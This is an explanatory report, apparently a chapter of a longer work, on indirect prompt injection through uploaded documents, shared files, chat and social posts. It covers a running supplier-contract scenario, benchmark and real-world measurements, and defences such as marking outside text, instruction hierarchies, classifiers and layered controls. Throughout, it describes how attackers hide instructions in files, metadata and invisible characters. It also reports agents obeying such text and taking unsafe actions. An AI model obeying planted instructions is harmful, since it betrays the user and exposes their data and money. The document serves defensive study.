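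A company can also delete too much. Motwani cites MemSecBench, a benchmark in which repairs often removed harmless memories along with the malicious one. The risk is greater if the software has merged notes from different sources. If the manager's own statement about the supplier and the contract's false one are now in a single entry, deleting that entry removes both.

Some memory systems mark an outdated note as invalid instead of deleting it, which preserves a history but may not stop an agent from using the note. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems with an old company policy and its replacement. None enforced the change in every case. Sometimes the system never recorded that the old policy was invalid, sometimes it hid that status from the application, and sometimes it showed the status but still returned the old policy. Two systems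 returned both policies, one of them only under a non-default setting. Both systems ranked the old policy first in every scenario, and agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The outdated policies came from the company, not an attacker, but an invalid note from a hostile contract could persist in the same way. After a clean-up, the company should therefore ask the assistant a question that would bring up the false note and check what the memory system returns.

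Indexes and stored copies need a similar check, because an index can lag behind a deletion and uploading a file to Copilot Chat leaves a copy in OneDrive. Until the contract's index entries and copies are gone, an assistant can read it again and save the same false note that the company just removed.

Derived documents take the most work to clean up. If the instructions copied themselves, as in Måløy's demonstration, a single document that still contains them can restart the spread. Each such document also looks like a normal internal file, with an employee as its author. Måløy suggested that documents made with AI should carry a record of their source material and the model's edits. This would let investigators trace the contract's influence from file to file, though it would not prevent an injection. Without such a record, they would have to examine every document that employees had drafted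 with Copilot since March.

Removing the hidden instructions from a report doesn't restore the figures that Copilot changed. Someone has to correct them using the company's accounts and tell everyone who received the report.

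## Documents compared with social content

The supplier could also reach the manager's assistant without sending a file, by putting the same instruction in a forum thread about packaging prices, in its own profile on a business network, or in a chat channel that the two companies share. These are all examples of social content, which includes posts, comments, profiles and chat messages that other people write on a shared platform. Social content and documents both reach the model as text in its context, but they differ in who can plant the text, how many agents read it and who might notice it.

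### Seven differences

| | Uploaded or imported document | Social content |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write | Anyone who can send, share or edit the file | Anyone with an account, or any member of a closed channel |
| Precision of targeting | High, since the sender often knows the reader and the task | Low for a public post, high for a direct message |
| Agents that one item reaches | Usually a few, in one organisation | Possibly every agent that reads the page |
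| Moderation | Usually none | Platform staff, volunteers and other readers |
| Room to hide text | Large | Small for a commenter, large for whoever controls the page |
| Private data usually within reach | The user's drive, and often email | Whatever accounts the agent has open |
| Apparent endorsement by the user | Common, because the user uploaded or owns the file | Rare |

Most of these tendencies have exceptions. A cloud drive can be as open to strangers as a forum, and a chat channel may admit only 20 employees. A forum post can reach thousands of agents, but they are doing different jobs with different tools, and its writer has to guess at both. A supplier who sends a manager a contract, by contrast, knows that the manager will ask about its terms. But a popular template or a public report gives an attacker both wide reach and a predictable task.

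Documents have moderators when an institution collects them, but a contract in a shared folder has none. According to *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026), the computer vision conference CVPR treats hidden prompts in submitted papers as an ethics violation that can lead to rejection without review. At ICML, a machine learning conference, the penalty can extend to an author's other submissions.

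Barach (2026) points out in *ResumeShield* that if a person may open the file, an attacker's instruction must survive extraction and stay invisible on the page. Office files and PDFs offer many places where an instruction can do both. A forum commenter usually gets a plain text box, and the site's software determines how the comment looks, though invisible characters may still get through.

The private data an attacker can reach through an agent depends on the agent's permissions, not on the type of content it reads. Agents that work with documents usually have access to more private data because users connect a drive to them. An agent that only looks up public discussions may expose nothing private except the conversation.

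Instructions are also common in legitimate social content. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) examined 39,026 posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that 18.4% contained language that could prompt another agent to act. This figure counts commands and similar wording, so it includes ordinary advice and is not a rate of attacks. A filter that blocked every instruction would block legitimate posts, just as it would block legitimate README files.

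### A comment in a document and a file in a channel

A supplier's comment on a shared draft contract is part of a document, and it can target the specific people negotiating the deal. But it is also a short remark by an outsider in a discussion thread, and the user who opened the draft hasn't endorsed it. Claude's Drive connector would leave the comment out, but another product's connector might add it to the context beside clauses that the company's own lawyers wrote.

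When a colleague posts a supplier's PDF in a chat channel, the message is social content that everyone in the channel can see and question. They may never open the PDF, which can hold as much hidden text as any other document. The PDF can also reach the assistant of every employee in the channel, with the apparent endorsement of the colleague who posted it.

In both cases, relying on the label "document" or "social content" leads to wrong answers to some of the seven questions. A company with strict rules for chat messages and loose ones for files would have to choose which rules to apply to the PDF, and either set would miss something. It is better to go by where each part came from, because that separates the supplier who wrote the PDF from the colleague who delivered it.

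### Tests on files, forums and chat

Some studies have compared these sources directly, using agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *Invisible Ink Threats* (2026), the researchers started each agent at the location of the hostile text, so the results did not depend on the agent's ability to find it. Attacks succeeded in 472 of 1,092 runs on Reddit (43.2%), 668 of 1,008 on the file storage service OwnCloud (66.3%) and 701 of 1,008 on the chat application RocketChat (69.5%).

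The study attributes the lower rate on Reddit to the unrelated threads and comments around the hostile post. The other two services displayed the hostile text more prominently. RocketChat gave the attacker a further advantage because a simulated expert delivered the instruction in conversation.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) also found that files were more dangerous than forum posts, but it found them more dangerous than chat as well. With no added protection, attacks through a shared PDF on OwnCloud succeeded in 76% of tasks with one model and 67% with another. On Reddit and RocketChat, the rates were between 13% and 38%.

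Files therefore worked much better for attackers than forum posts in both studies, while chat was close to files in one and close to forums in the other. *RedTeamCUA* (2025), an earlier comparison, suggests two reasons why chat might work well for an attacker. Agents may trust a direct message more than a public comment, and sending data to someone is natural in a messaging application. These reasons don't apply to social content in general.

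The clutter explanation would also apply to some documents. *IntraGuard* (2026) argues that instructions planted in academic manuscripts are easily diluted, because manuscripts are longer and more varied than résumés. If so, an instruction in a two-page price quote might succeed more often than the same instruction in a 200-page contract.

### The DeepSeek Harness study

*Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that covers more kinds of content. The researchers, at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, tested an open-source framework for building agents, running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They gave the agent six tools for reading content and eight for sensitive actions such as sending email, running commands and transferring money. The action tools were simulated and only recorded each call.

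The study used 16 channels (kinds of content that could carry the attack) and 35 attacker goals. Each combination had a text mode, which supplied the content as plain text, and a file mode, which built a file in the channel's format and extracted the text from it. That makes 1,120 cases. The researchers ran each case with 13 versions of the attack, one plain and 12 altered to be more persuasive or harder to detect, for a total of 14,560 runs.

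The attacks fully succeeded in 5.6% of runs according to a rule-based program, and in 5.3% according to a language model used as a second judge. The agent explicitly refused in 68.4% of runs. Making the attack more sophisticated often didn't help. In text mode, nine of the 12 altered versions did worse than the plain one, although the best succeeded about 17% of the time.

The table gives the rule-based success rates for seven of the channels.

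| Channel | Text mode | File mode |
|---|---|---|
| Document | 5.5% | 7.3% |
| Spreadsheet | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| PDF metadata | 6.4% | 3.3% |
| Web page | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| Chat message | 9.5% | 1.3% |
| Skill | 14.3% | 16.0% |
| Hidden Unicode characters | 0.0% | 25.5% |

In file mode, documents seem more dangerous than web pages, at 7.3% against 4.4%. Each figure comes from 455 runs, so the comparison is between 33 successes and 20. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

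√(0.073 × 0.927 / 455 + 0.044 × 0.956 / 455) ≈ 0.0155,

or about 1.6 percentage points. The observed difference is 2.9 points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 5.9. Since the interval includes zero, the result leans towards documents but does not establish a difference. In text mode the two channels are almost equal.

The runs aren't independent either. The 455 runs in each channel are 35 goals multiplied by 13 versions of the attack, so a single goal that worked with every version would add 13 successes, which is the whole gap between 33 and 20. Such clustering usually makes the uncertainty larger than the formula gives. Both channels used the same goals and versions, so matching the runs might give a more precise comparison, but the published totals don't allow this.

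The result for chat messages is much clearer, with 43 successes in text mode and six in file mode. Chat was more dangerous than documents in text mode but far less dangerous in file mode, so the study gives no stable ranking of documents and social content. Ying and colleagues don't explain the drop, but they conclude that the way a test packages its content can decide the result. Their main example is hidden Unicode, which never succeeded as plain text but succeeded in 116 of 455 runs in file mode.

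Hidden characters can appear in posts as well as documents, since people can paste them in. The 25.5% rate may also be too high, because the study gives channel rates only from the rule-based judge, which can wrongly count a matching word or tool call as full obedience. For one family of altered attacks, that judge gave a rate of 13.6% in both modes, while the language-model judge gave about 9%.

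Three of the 35 attacker goals required only that the agent output a particular string, and the other 32 required an action. A language model judged that attacks succeeded in 35.7% of runs with output goals and 2.5% of runs with action goals. The three output goals were used in 1,248 runs, so they account for about 445 of the 772 successes, more than half. The success rate for each channel combines both kinds of goal, so the 7.3% rate for documents is not the risk that a contract will cause the agent to send an email or make a payment.

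Printing a string is easier than quietly leaving a penalty clause out of a summary, so the 35.7% figure is not an estimate of the risk of a distorted summary. The direction of the gap is still plausible, because an agent that has learned to be careful with payments may be less careful about what it writes. The results come from one model in one configuration, and Ying and colleagues do not present them as general rates.

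### Hidden text on the social web

*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) covers only web content. It presents OpenRAG-Soc, a benchmark for systems that search a collection of pages and answer questions from what they find. The benchmark has 6,200 pages in the style of social media, each with a harmless counterpart. Hostile instructions appear in five kinds of places, including hidden sections, image descriptions and invisible characters. An attack counts as successful if the model follows the instruction in its answer, so the benchmark doesn't measure harmful actions.

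The average attack success rate was 24.9% when the only defence was a standing instruction to ignore commands in retrieved text. Guo and Wei then tested three more defences. Sanitisation removes hidden or off-screen page elements, and normalisation removes invisible and look-alike characters. The third requires the model to cite a retrieved passage for every sentence of its answer.

| Place of the instruction | No added defence | Sanitisation | Normalisation | All three |
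|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden sections | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Accessibility labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Invisible characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Each cleaning step worked on some hiding places for injected instructions and did almost nothing for others, so a company that used only one would leave a large gap in its defences. Sanitisation added a median of only 31 milliseconds to queries that took about a second, and the two cleaning steps together reduced the share of questions the system could answer by only about two percentage points.

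About half of the attacks that still succeeded used instructions in the visible text, which cleaning is not designed to remove. Guo and Wei also tested 2,350 real blogs, product documents and forum pages. All three defences reduced the attack success rate on these pages from 22.7% to 4.3%, and from 28.9% to 5.4% for adaptive attacks.

The models included versions of Llama 3 and Mistral that are now old, so the relative effect of the defences is more informative than the rates. The attacker in the benchmark also controls whole web pages. An ordinary commenter can't usually create hidden sections on someone else's site, so several of these attacks are closer to a hostile document than to a hostile comment. The same kinds of cleaning would make sense for files, but the benchmark includes only about 200 items from PDFs and image files, with no separate rates for them.

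### Tailored instructions

The contract's main advantage over a public post is that the supplier can predict the manager's request. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, measured how much such knowledge helps. They put hostile text in copies of six websites, including Gmail, Google Calendar and LinkedIn, and counted an attack as successful when the agent clicked a planted button or link. Attacks succeeded in about 25% of 3,780 runs across six models, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

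For two tasks, the researchers then changed up to a fifth of the attack's wording to refer to the user's request. In the calendar task, successful attacks rose from 7 of 210 runs (3.3%) to 39 (18.6%). In a food delivery task, they rose from 14 of 210 (6.7%) to 35 (16.7%). The effect varied by model. The delivery attack never succeeded against GPT-5 in either form, and it succeeded slightly less often against DeepSeek-R1 when it was tailored.

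Korgul and colleagues warn that the sample is small and shouldn't be generalised to all injections. The results still support the idea that an attacker who knows the task has an advantage. But that attacker could equally be a customer sending a direct message, and TRAP contains no uploaded documents, so the results don't show that files are more dangerous.

A further experiment on the LinkedIn copy tested how the location of the injected text affects attack success. The user asked where a job candidate was allowed to work. Attacks succeeded 4% of the time when placed in a random post in the main feed and 52% of the time in the "About" section of the candidate's profile. When the user told the agent to look in the "About" section, the rate there was 59%. An attached contract is similar to that section, since the manager expects the agent to find the answer in the contract.

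### Injections in real use

Researchers planted all the attacks above. To find injections planted by other people, Khodayari et al. (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 known phrases and checked the matches partly by hand. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections.

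The largest group of these instructions was meant to make a model produce nonsense. Some others were meant to keep AI systems from copying a site's content or to reveal that a visitor was a bot. Most weren't attacks on users, and only 13 were meant to obtain secret information. In the archive, website operators had placed 80.6% of the injections. Another 17.6% were in material that outsiders had supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in user contributions such as comments.

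The researchers also gave 13 models pages containing 100 of the real injections and asked for summaries. The models followed 3.9% of the injections when they received the pages as plain text and 1.1% when they received the full code. Converting a page to plain text removes the signs that a passage was hidden, as does extracting text from a file.

Google searched the same archive for a report in April 2026 and found mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business, and messages that tried to guide AI systems or keep them away. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the few that aimed to steal data were unsophisticated. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint published evidence of injections on live web pages in the same week. Planted instructions are evidence of attempted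 attacks, and Google's report does not identify any agent that obeyed one.

Neither archive search provides much evidence about social media. Common Crawl omits most sites that require a login, and Google has left social media for a separate study. The 1.8% share for user contributions may therefore reflect the archive's contents more than what people post.

The best evidence for documents comes from recruitment. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés held by the recruitment company hireEZ. Its detector flagged 2,030 of them, or about 1%, as containing deliberately hidden text. In more than 90% of those, the hidden text was only data, such as lists of skills. Only about 140 contained instructions to a model, or about one in 1,400 of all the résumés examined.

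Search Engine Journal's heading for its report on the study put the share of résumés with hidden instructions at 1%, more than ten times the study's result. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, probably to get past older screening software. In the longer-running of the two datasets, the rate was between 0.6% and 0.8% before 2024, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025.

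Zhang and colleagues call their 1% estimate a conservative lower bound, but it could be too high or too low. They estimate that about 14% of the flagged résumés were false alarms. They also checked 100 of the résumés that two detectors had passed and found no hidden text. That result is still compatible with hidden text in up to about 3% of the passed résumés, and a rate that high would mean the detectors missed more cases than they caught. They did not test whether the hidden text affected anyone's chances.

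Other real cases have been found only in small numbers. In July 2026, Ya'el Courtney, a researcher at Stanford, found hidden prompts in several applications for a laboratory job, according to Search Engine Journal. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 papers on the preprint site arXiv with hidden instructions to AI reviewers. That count can't give a rate, because the search covered only particular phrases and authors can remove a prompt before they publish. Some hidden instructions in papers are defensive. *IntraGuard* proposes that conferences insert their own to deter reviewers from delegating the whole review to a chatbot.

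Applicants and authors send their files to strangers who have to read them, and they have an obvious reason to cheat. Neither is true of a typical file in a company's drive. The figure of one in 1,400 shows that people do plant instructions in real documents, but it is a poor guide to whether the manager's next contract will contain any.

### Why private drives are hard to survey

Anyone can download public web pages, and Common Crawl has already collected billions of them, but no equivalent archive exists for private drives. A researcher would need permission from each owner, and the files may contain trade secrets or personal details about people who never agreed to take part. Zhang and colleagues could study résumés because hireEZ already held them and removed personal information first. Privacy rules and contracts still prevent them from releasing the files, so nobody else can check their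 count directly.

A storage provider could scan the files it holds and publish only the totals. It would need a legal basis, and its customers might object. If it asked for volunteers, the companies that agreed might be more careful about security than those that refused.

The sample would also have to be very large, because a contract aimed at one manager may exist in only two or three copies. If one file in a million contained a hostile instruction, researchers would need a random sample of about three million files for a 95% chance of finding one, and the résumé study had fewer than 200,000.

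Direct messages and closed chat channels are as hard to survey as private documents. Which attacks researchers can count depends on whether the content is public, so surveys are least likely to include the most precisely targeted attacks, whether through documents or social content.

### Measured and argued differences

Targeting has the best experimental support of the seven differences. In TRAP, tailoring an instruction to the task raised its success rate, though the evidence covers only two tasks. The tests on computer-use agents show that injections work better in files than in forum posts, but they don't isolate the cause. The DeepSeek Harness study doesn't establish that documents are more dangerous than web pages, and its results for chat reverse depending on the format.

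The claims about reach, moderation and private data are reasonable given how people normally use drives and platforms, but none of these studies measures how much these factors change the risk. The claim about endorsement is the least certain. Researchers could test it by giving an agent the same contract as an upload, a shared file, a chat attachment and a forum post, with the same request and tools each time. Until someone does, companies have no good experimental evidence for trusting a stranger's text more because it arrived in a file.

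## Teaching models to resist, and screening files

A company whose assistant reads strangers' files can try to make the model less likely to obey instructions in them. Software can mark outside text before the model reads it, training can teach the model to rank instructions by source, and classifiers can screen files for injections. These methods lower the chance that a supplier's hidden instruction works, but they do little about an altered price or a missing pressure limit, which call for rebuilding the page as a person would see it. Each method also needs information about the file that is often missing by the time the file reaches the model.

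### Marking outside text

Microsoft's spotlighting changes how outside text looks to the model. As Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues explain in *LLMail-Inject* (2025), the software puts delimiters with a random ending around the text and replaces the spaces in it with a short random string. The model's standing instructions include a rule against following instructions in text marked this way. In the supplier's contract, the string would appear between every two words, so a sentence on page 40 would be marked as clearly as the first line.

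Because marking alters the text itself, it may work better than role tags, which had little effect in the tests by Ye and colleagues. But the model still has to act on the mark, and the false-memory tests showed that models differ in how reliably they do so.

The software only has to identify which text came from outside. This is easy when a connector fetches a file, because everything the connector returns is outside text. It is harder when the manager pastes two clauses of the contract into a message, because the software receives a single block of text from the user. A memo that Copilot drafted from the contract would also go unmarked if the rule covered only files from other companies. Marking every file would cover the memo, but the model would then be told to ignore the company's own checklists, README files and skills, which it is supposed to follow.

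### Ranking instructions by source

Training can build a similar preference into the model. OpenAI's 2024 instruction hierarchy trains a model to prioritize developer messages over user messages, and both over tool output. The training examples contain conflicts between these levels, and the model learns to follow the higher one.

StruQ, a method from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, resembles the parameterised queries that protect databases. It puts the request and the data in separate parts of the input, divided by reserved separators, and filters any imitation of those separators out of the data. The researchers then train the model on examples in which the data contains an instruction and the correct answer ignores it. Its successor, SecAlign, trains the model to prefer an answer that does the user's task over one that obeys the injection. Meta SecAlign is an open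 model trained this way. Unlike the separation in a database, this separation is learned and can fail.

Large developers now generate training attacks automatically. Google DeepMind (2025) describes training Gemini on realistic scenarios in which an automated attacker tries to extract sensitive information and the correct response is to answer the user's original request. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. Both developers also have to check that their models still do ordinary work, since a model that ignored everything in a document couldn't be used to review contracts.

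This kind of training needs a correct source label for each piece of text. A file that arrives as tool output correctly gets a low rank. But an upload may be in the same message as the user's question, and a model that ranked text strictly by role would then give the supplier's clauses the same authority as the manager's request. A developer can avoid this by putting uploads in a separate data section, but the label would still not distinguish the supplier's words from those of a colleague who edited the same file.

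Text length may also matter. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model trained with the instruction hierarchy, succeeded more often when the context was longer, and Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that this may be a limit of the training. *IntraGuard* suggests that length has the opposite effect in academic manuscripts, so its overall effect remains unclear.

### Screening before and after the model reads

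A classifier can check a file for injections before the model receives it. Microsoft's Prompt Shield is a small model trained for this purpose. A developer can also prompt a general language model to classify the text, but this usually costs more, and an injection in the text could change that model's output too.

Other detectors work after the model has read the file but before it acts. TaskTracker compares the model's internal activations before and after the model processes outside text, and uses a simple classifier to detect whether the model's task has shifted. This requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service don't normally have. In many of its products, Anthropic runs detectors called prompt injection probes, which inspect tool results before Claude acts on them.

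A text classifier needs the same text that the model will receive. If the two use different extractors, the classifier may approve a version of the contract that the model never reads. Information about the file's structure also helps, as the *CrackedPDFs* study showed for hidden text. The classifier may also need the user's request. "Send the signed copy to our accounts department" is a normal sentence in a contract, but it may be an attack if the agent is meant to do the sending.

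Abdelnabi and colleagues tested these defences in a public contest between December 2024 and April 2025. The 839 participants knew which defences they faced and submitted 461,640 emails intended to make a simulated assistant send an unauthorised message. Text classifiers caught only 60% to 68% of the attacks, partly because many resembled ordinary business email. The language-model judge caught 99.4%, and getting past it took five to six times as many attempts as getting past a text classifier.

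About 29,000 different emails made the model call the tool, but only about 3,000 of them also evaded the defences. Attacks that the detectors caught were much more likely to have worked on the model than attacks they missed. Wording mild enough to pass the detector therefore tends to have less effect on the model. This is a good reason to combine detection with training, and combining defences considerably reduced the attacks' success in the contest.

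### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a very accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one file in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 99% of hostile files and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million files, 100 are hostile and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless files. The probability that a flagged file is hostile is

99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098,

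or about 1%.

This calculation assumes that one file in 10,000 contains an attack, and that both accuracy rates hold for the company's own files and the attacks it receives. If the rate were one in 1,400, as Zhang and colleagues found for résumés, about 7% of alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct at one in 10,000, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless file in 10,000. Abdelnabi and colleagues set their classifiers to keep false alarms below 5%, which is reasonable for a contest but would be hard to tolerate in an office.

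The detector in this example is still useful. It passes 989,902 files, of which only one is hostile, so the risk from a file that passes is about a hundredth of the original risk. But blocking every flagged file would annoy people, because about 10,000 of those files are harmless. A product could respond more mildly, for instance by withholding the suspicious passage from the model and telling the user. The 99% figure would fall if attackers learned what the detector misses.

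### Google's layers for Workspace

Google combines several of these methods to protect Gemini in Gmail, Docs and its other Workspace apps. In June 2025 it listed five defences that it uses on top of the model's own training. Classifiers screen content for injections, and "security thought reinforcement" adds reminders for the model to keep to the user's task. Google also removes suspicious links and unsafe formatting from answers, asks users to confirm certain actions, and notifies them when it has stopped an attack. Removing links and asking for confirmation limit what an injection can make the model do, so they can help even when the classifiers and the training fail.

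These defences need frequent updates. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes how Google looks for new attacks. Specialist teams imitate attackers, software generates and refines attacks, and outside researchers report flaws for rewards. Google also follows public reports of attacks on other products. Its staff reproduce each new attack, check whether it duplicates a known one, classify it by technique and effect, and assign someone to handle it.

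A tool called Simula then generates variants of the catalogued attacks. Google uses some variants to retrain its classifiers and keeps others for testing. It also refines the instructions for defences that rely on a language model, and trains Gemini on the new examples. Retraining takes time, so in urgent cases Google can change a central set of rules, for example to block a particular text pattern. An attacker may avoid such a rule by rewording, so it is mainly a temporary measure until the slower fixes are ready.

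Google measures an improvement by simulating attacks on apps such as Gmail and Docs with and without the new defence. This shows what each layer contributes, which a single overall rate would not. But the test attacks are variants of ones already in the catalogue, so the results could overstate how well a defence handles a new attack. The *CrackedPDFs* detector had the same weakness. Gavish gives no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much risk remains with all the layers in place.

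### AgentDojo

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets researchers compare defences on the same tasks. It simulates an office workspace, a chat platform, a bank and a travel service. The workspace includes email, a calendar and a cloud drive, so an agent may have to find a file, read it and act on what it contains. The benchmark has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases. Each security case pairs a user task with an attacker's goal.

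In a security case, the benchmark places an attacker's instruction in data that a tool will return, such as the text of a file in the drive. A program then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Both checks are needed because an agent that refused to open any file would resist every injection but fail the tasks that require reading one. The drive tasks are more like fetching a file through a connector than reading an upload, because the text arrives as tool output.

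AgentDojo's weakness is its limited range of attacks. According to Abdelnabi and colleagues, benchmarks of this kind contain 100 to 1,000 examples based on fixed templates. A simple classifier reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 8%. Attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded less than 5% of the time on older benchmarks, but when the researchers replayed attacks from their contest, the rate was 32% for Meta SecAlign, 47% for GPT-5 mini and 58% for GPT-4o. The attacks also succeeded 28% to 45% of the time when the researchers adapted them to file-management tasks, so the problem was not confined to email. A low attack success rate on AgentDojo is a reason to test a defence further, but it is weak evidence that the defence would stop a determined supplier.

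### Results for current models

Developers publish some of their own test results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from September, include results on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark contains about 1,800 attacks from public contests and covers coding, tool use and computer use. The attackers' goals include stealing data, destroying it and making payments.

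With 15 attempts per scenario, an attacker had a 1.0% chance of at least one success against Fable 5.1, 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra, and 27.0% against OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In Anthropic's comparison, the best model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2%. OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on, but Anthropic left out its injection-specific protections, so those protections don't explain Fable 5.1's lead. Anthropic's other safety classifiers redirected 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model, but the attack success rate was about the same in those runs.

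Neither card gives a separate rate for uploaded files. Anthropic divides its tests into coding, tool use, computer use and browsing. Tool use is the closest to a connector. In that category, the attacks in the Gray Swan benchmark never succeeded against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts. In computer use, the success rate was 4.1%. OpenAI used to report a test called "Connectors" but has retired it because recent models score too highly for it to be informative. GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score on it in June, according to the security company NeuralTrust. A perfect score on a fixed test shows that those attacks no longer work, but not how the model would respond to new ones.

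In OpenAI's own indirect injection tests, the attack success rate fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* lists uploaded files as one way injected instructions can reach an agent. It also cautions that these rates describe OpenAI's test environments and are not the probability of a breach in real use.

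There is less public evidence about Google's newest models. The tests that Gavish describes cover documents, but no rates have been published. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon in *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long office tasks, and knows of no other benchmark that has achieved any. If no other benchmark has, Gemini 4 Carbon is unusually hard to attack, though not immune.

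All these rates depend on the attacks in the test. In July, The Decoder reported a 2.0% attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September, when Anthropic's results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, the rate for the same model was 4.8%.

Anthropic also reports a coding test in which Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models, then ran it on the newer ones. The attacker had 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. For models using extended reasoning, the table compares these results with those from the fixed attacks.

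| Model | Fixed attacks, within 15 attempts | Trained attacker, no probes | Trained attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts; 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.42% of attempts; 20 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% of attempts; 27 of 40 scenarios | 0.39% of attempts; 11 of 40 scenarios |

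Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on the fixed attacks but considerably worse against the trained attacker. The tests cover different tasks, so the comparison isn't clean, but a company choosing between the two models could reach opposite decisions depending on which result it used. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 did better than both against the trained attacker, with only 0.3% of attempts succeeding without probes, so the most capable model evidently isn't always the most resistant. The probes reduced the success rate by more than three quarters for every model in the table, so screening can add substantial protection beyond training.

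Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5, which matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in its *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), followed in November, so the Fable 5.1 figures are one release old.

### Many attempts at a low success rate

A small chance of success adds up over many attempts. Suppose 200 hostile files reach an assistant and each has a 0.5% chance of making it obey. The probability that at least one succeeds is

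1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or about 63%. The attacker doesn't have to send all the files to one company. With one file sent to each of 200 companies, there is the same 63% chance of at least one victim.

The calculation assumes that every file has the same chance of success and that the outcomes are independent, but real attempts are often related. If an attacker sends the same contract to 200 companies that use the same assistant, the attack may fail at nearly all of them or succeed at many.

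In Anthropic's coding test with probes, 0.39% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. If every attempt had independently had that chance, 200 attempts would have produced at least one success in about 54% of scenarios. The actual figure was 11 of 40, or 28%, because the successes were concentrated in some scenarios that were much more vulnerable than average.

### Whether a low rate is enough

Attack success rates have fallen quickly. In one email test, an automated attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, according to SecurityWeek. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attackers in a computer-use test of Claude Opus 4.6 had a 78.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards. By July, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent had failed in all 129 test scenarios. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least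 prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

If this continues, these methods may be enough for many uses. At a success rate of 0.05%, the 200 hostile files would have about a 10% chance of at least one success, and few companies will probably receive that many. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually lack the advantages of its trained attacker, because they don't know how the target has set up its agent and risk detection with repeated attempts. A manager who wants a summary of a supplier's brochure, and who will check the important figures anyway, could reasonably accept the remaining risk. Companies accept a similar risk with email, since some employees will occasionally believe a phishing message.

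The objection is that an average over test attacks guarantees nothing about the particular attack a company will face. A motivated attacker will look for the tasks and wordings that work rather than send a representative sample. Defences that do well against a fixed set of attacks generally do much worse once attackers can adapt to them. Even if the 129 scenarios in the browser test were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The Decoder called the browser result a big deal, but also noted OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

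The improvement makes low-stakes uses considerably safer. It is a weaker argument for giving the same assistant access to the rival bids and the power to send email, because one successful attack could then do more harm than all the time saved is worth. For that use, the company also needs restrictions on the assistant's tools that still work when the model follows the supplier's injected instructions.

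## Limiting what a misled agent can do

Training and screening make the supplier's hidden instruction less likely to work. Other defences limit what the agent can do once it has worked. Ordinary software applies these limits outside the model, so they don't depend on the model detecting the attack. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* offers a rule of thumb for designing them, which is that an attacker with a prompt injection can make an agent do anything it can do for its user.

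Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose the stricter principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any action that could damage the system or reveal its data. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can guarantee this. Each of their six designs therefore rules out some tasks to limit more firmly what untrusted text can do in the others.

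### Least privilege

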